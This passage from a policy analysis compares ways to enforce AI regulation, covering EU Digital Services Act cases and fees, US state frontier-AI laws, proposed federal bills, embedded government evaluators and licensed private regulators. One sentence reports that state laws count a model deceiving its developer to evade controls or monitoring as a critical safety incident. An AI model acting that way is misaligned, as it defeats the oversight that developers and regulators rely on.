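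| Company and subject | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Time from opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: misleading blue ticks, advertising records and researchers' access to data | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| AliExpress: illegal products | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Temu: assessment of the risk from illegal products | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
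| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | No decision yet | 31 months so far |
| TikTok: rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | None | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 15 weeks |

In the three cases that led to fines, the Commission sent information requests before it opened proceedings, and then checked what the companies had written against other evidence. For Temu, it used mystery shopping, in which testers buy products as ordinary customers. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic electrical safety tests and that many baby toys posed medium or high risks. Temu's own assessment had relied on general information, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*.

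In the Meta case, officials compared the company's reports over time. The risk of scam advertisements had remained largely unchanged across four yearly risk assessments of Facebook and Instagram, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). This suggested that Meta had identified a problem and done too little about it, although any one of the reports might have looked acceptable by itself.

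The AI Office could use both methods. It could repeat tests that a provider had described, and it could compare successive model reports. Repeating a test would not reveal whether the provider had skipped it.

The TikTok case was by far the fastest. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over a programme that rewarded users of the TikTok Lite app for watching videos, and announced the same day that it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. The threat of an immediate ban probably achieved more than a distant fine would have, but TikTok was giving up only a new, optional feature, and an AI company would fight much harder to keep its main model on the market.

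A fine doesn't always solve the underlying problem. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to improve its risk assessment. Three weeks later it issued preliminary findings in a second case, about whether Temu does enough to reduce the risk. Rijo reports that Temu requires safety test reports from sellers for only a very small share of products and often doesn't check the ones it receives. The AI Act also separates assessing a risk from reducing it. The Commission may find it easier to start with a case about poor assessment, because it can prove that with documents.

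The DSA cases suggest that the first fine for a model provider is a long way off. If the Commission opened proceedings in January 2027 and took as long as it did in the three cases that ended in fines, it would reach a decision between August 2028 and May 2029. By then the provider would probably have replaced the model.

The Commission also has stronger powers under the DSA than it has over model providers. It can impose fines of up to 6% of turnover, twice the AI Act's limit for model providers. It can order a company to preserve evidence, as it did with TikTok in December 2024 and X a month later. AliExpress may also face periodic penalties if it fails to comply with the decision against it, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

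### A fee that pays for the supervisors

The DSA requires the Commission to charge the companies on its list a yearly fee. The total covers the estimated cost of supervision, and each service's share depends on its number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income.

In 2025 the European Commission collected €54.8 million for its work in 2026, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It spent €42.6 million on fee-funded tasks during 2025, about half of it on the equivalent of 138 full-time employees, or nearly six for each of the 24 services then on the list. The Commission sent more than 80 information requests that year.

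Even with this money, the Commission recruited people later than planned and spent €15.7 million less than it had forecast. It will take this surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

A similar fee could pay for a much larger AI Office. DSA staff cost about €153,000 each in 2025. At that rate, expanding the two main enforcement units from 71 people to the 160 that Pour Demain recommended would cost about €13.6 million a year. If 12 providers of systemic-risk models shared the cost equally, each would pay about €1.1 million.

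The DSA's cap on supervisory fees would fit AI companies badly. A provider with a net income of €2 billion would pay at most €1 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were. Lawmakers could base the cap on turnover instead.

Under the DSA, companies must pay the fees and can't choose another supervisor. This leaves little risk that the regulator will go easy on them because they fund it, which is the usual objection to such fees. Litigation is a more practical problem, with eleven court cases over the fees pending in March 2026. The EU's General Court had already annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, although it left them in effect provisionally, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees*. The Commission had set out part of its method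 in decisions addressed to the companies, when it should have used a general rule that the European Parliament and member states could veto. A law creating an AI fee would therefore need to say clearly how the Commission should calculate it.

### Three state laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks, publish reports on their models, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general enforces these duties, and whistleblowers are the only private parties who can sue, over violations of their own rights. They can recover legal fees if they win, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

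California's SB 53 covers some of what happens inside companies more clearly than the AI Act does. It requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. European lawyers still disagree about how far the AI Act covers unreleased models.

The state laws' definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, but they also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They could therefore cover some warning signs that fall outside the EU's definition of a serious incident.

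New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state has already opened registration for these companies. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and private parties cannot sue under the law.

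If a developer learned on 1 March 2027 that its model had caused a death, its report would be due on 4 March in New York, 11 March under the EU's Code of Practice, and 16 March in California.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The rest of the law takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two laws, so the attorney general will probably enforce it and private lawsuits will probably play little part. An audit could reveal skipped tests, but if developers choose their own auditors, it will have the same weakness as an audit under the DSA.

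The argument for the state laws is that they produce evidence with little public spending. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report influenced SB 53, call the principle "trust but verify". California leaves much of the verifying to employees and to outsiders such as the Midas Project, which compared an OpenAI release with the company's framework.

The main objection is that the states can do little once they find a breach. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by breaking its framework. Even if it were certain to be caught, a $1 million penalty would not deter it unless a court found more than 20 separate violations. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), none of the state laws gives officials the power to stop a dangerous model. Attorneys general can also use other laws. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, accuses the company of creating a public nuisance. But such a case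 might not begin until something has gone wrong.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The US federal government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models without a law designed for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The government cited a known method of bypassing the models' safeguards but did not publish the order or a specific security finding.

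The government acted within three days of the models' public release, much faster than the Commission is likely to act under Article 93. But Anthropic could not check the evidence against a published legal standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

Congress was considering three main proposals for such a law in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

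- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. The July version required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

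Government evaluators could do what METR's team does at Anthropic, but the company could not choose them or end their access. They could watch engineers run the cyberattack tests instead of reading about them months later. This is feasible because there are few leading developers. Six evaluators at each of five companies would be 30 people, fewer than the AI Office's safety unit employs. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) also suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

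The main objection is *regulatory capture*, in which officials come to serve the industry they supervise. Evaluators who work beside engineers every day may adopt their view of which risks matter, or hope for a job at the company. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why it had missed problems before the financial crisis. Beim found that its bank supervisors, some of whom worked inside the banks, had been too deferential to them. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this risk, but each team would need time to learn how a new company works.

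An approval requirement also depends on staffing. If officials can assess four models a year and companies want to release ten, the government must either delay six releases or approve models it has not examined properly.

The proposals also raise the question of whether federal law should replace state law. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, could have overridden all three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

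None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so companies would have to follow several sets of rules. But a state could still act if the federal regulator became too lenient. The EU has no such safeguard for models.

### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield wants governments to license private companies as regulators. She sets out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which she wrote with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

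Under this system, the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk from cyberattacks. Private regulators develop their own methods for achieving those results and apply for licences. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the required results, and can fine them or withdraw their licences if they don't.

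Supporters argue that governments are too slow and have too few specialists to write detailed rules for AI. Private regulators can pay higher salaries than the AI Office and would have a reason to invent better and cheaper tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes a related system, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" (Capitol Releases).

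When firms can choose their regulator, regulators may compete to be lenient. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, switched to a new federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised and so had a reason to attract them. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the agency. The housing crash might have ruined Countrywide under any supervisor, but few people would now defend letting lenders choose their supervisor this way.

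*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides more systematic evidence that supervisors differ in strictness. It covers American banks that state and federal supervisors inspected in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. Because the schedule determined who inspected each bank, differences between the banks could not explain the gap. A company free to choose its regulator would have good reason to pick the more lenient one.

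Hadfield proposes that the government punish regulators whose clients cause too much harm. This works best when accidents are frequent. Suppose three AI companies use a lenient regulator, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, compared with 0.1% under a strict regulator. Over five years, the lenient regulator would still have an 86% chance of no catastrophes, and the strict one 98.5%, so the government could hardly tell them apart by results.

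The government would therefore have to inspect the regulators' work, for example by repeating some of their tests. It could also assign regulators to companies, which would remove most of the incentive to be lenient. But then regulators could no longer win clients by offering better methods, and the government would need many of the specialists that the system was meant to save it from hiring.

### The designs compared

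| Design | Who detects breaches | Who pays | Who decides | Who can force action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for models | AI Office, with help from the Scientific Panel, complaints and insiders | Mainly the EU budget | Commission | Commission, which can fine providers and have models withdrawn |
| Digital Services Act | Commission, yearly auditors and vetted researchers | Platforms, through the fee and their audit costs | Commission | Commission, through fines, periodic penalties and interim measures |
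| California's SB 53 | Employees, outsiders who read published reports, and the attorney general | Developers pay for their own reports | A court | Attorney general, by suing |
| New York's RAISE Act | State officials who receive reports, and outsiders | Developers pay for their own reports | A court | Attorney general, by suing |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors from 2028 | Probably developers | Probably a court | Probably the attorney general, by suing |
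| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Probably the federal budget | A regulator in the Commerce Department | The same regulator, which could block models |
| Licensed private regulators | The private regulator | AI companies | The private regulator, under government supervision | The private regulator, and the government through its licence |

In every design except the last, a public body or a court decides whether a company has broken the rules. The designs differ more in how that body gets its evidence. The DSA and the Illinois law make companies pay someone to look for breaches, while California and New York mostly wait for a report, a complaint or a visible failure.

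### What the EU could adopt without new legislation

The AI Office could make its information requests routine. Christoph suggested asking every signatory of the Code of Practice to show how it keeps its commitments. If officials asked the same questions each year, they could look for risks that a company keeps describing but does not reduce, as they did with Meta. They could also ask for the incident reports and audits that providers prepare for American states.

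The Commission could publish a dated list of its enforcement steps against named model providers, as it does for platforms under the DSA. Christoph thinks visible early steps under the DSA led platforms to take the law more seriously. Employees and customers could also use the list to see which investigations their evidence might help.

A provider could also agree to an outside monitor. When AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, the arrangement included a *monitoring trustee*, an independent monitor who checks whether a company keeps its promises. A model provider's binding commitments under Article 93 could likewise include a monitor whom the Commission approves and the provider pays. The Code of Practice could also ask signatories to accept yearly audits of their test records, although companies that disliked the change could leave the Code.

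OpenAI will soon face compulsory audits under an existing law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). ChatGPT was designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the additional duties this brings begin four months after the company is notified. OpenAI will then have to assess the service's risks, pay for yearly audits and give vetted researchers access to data. The auditors will check compliance with the DSA, so they may never check whether OpenAI properly tested the underlying model.

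The EU would need new legislation to require audits of all model providers, charge them a supervisory fee or let the Commission order them to preserve evidence. The Commission can't use the DSA fee to pay for supervising models, because the law reserves that money for work under the DSA.
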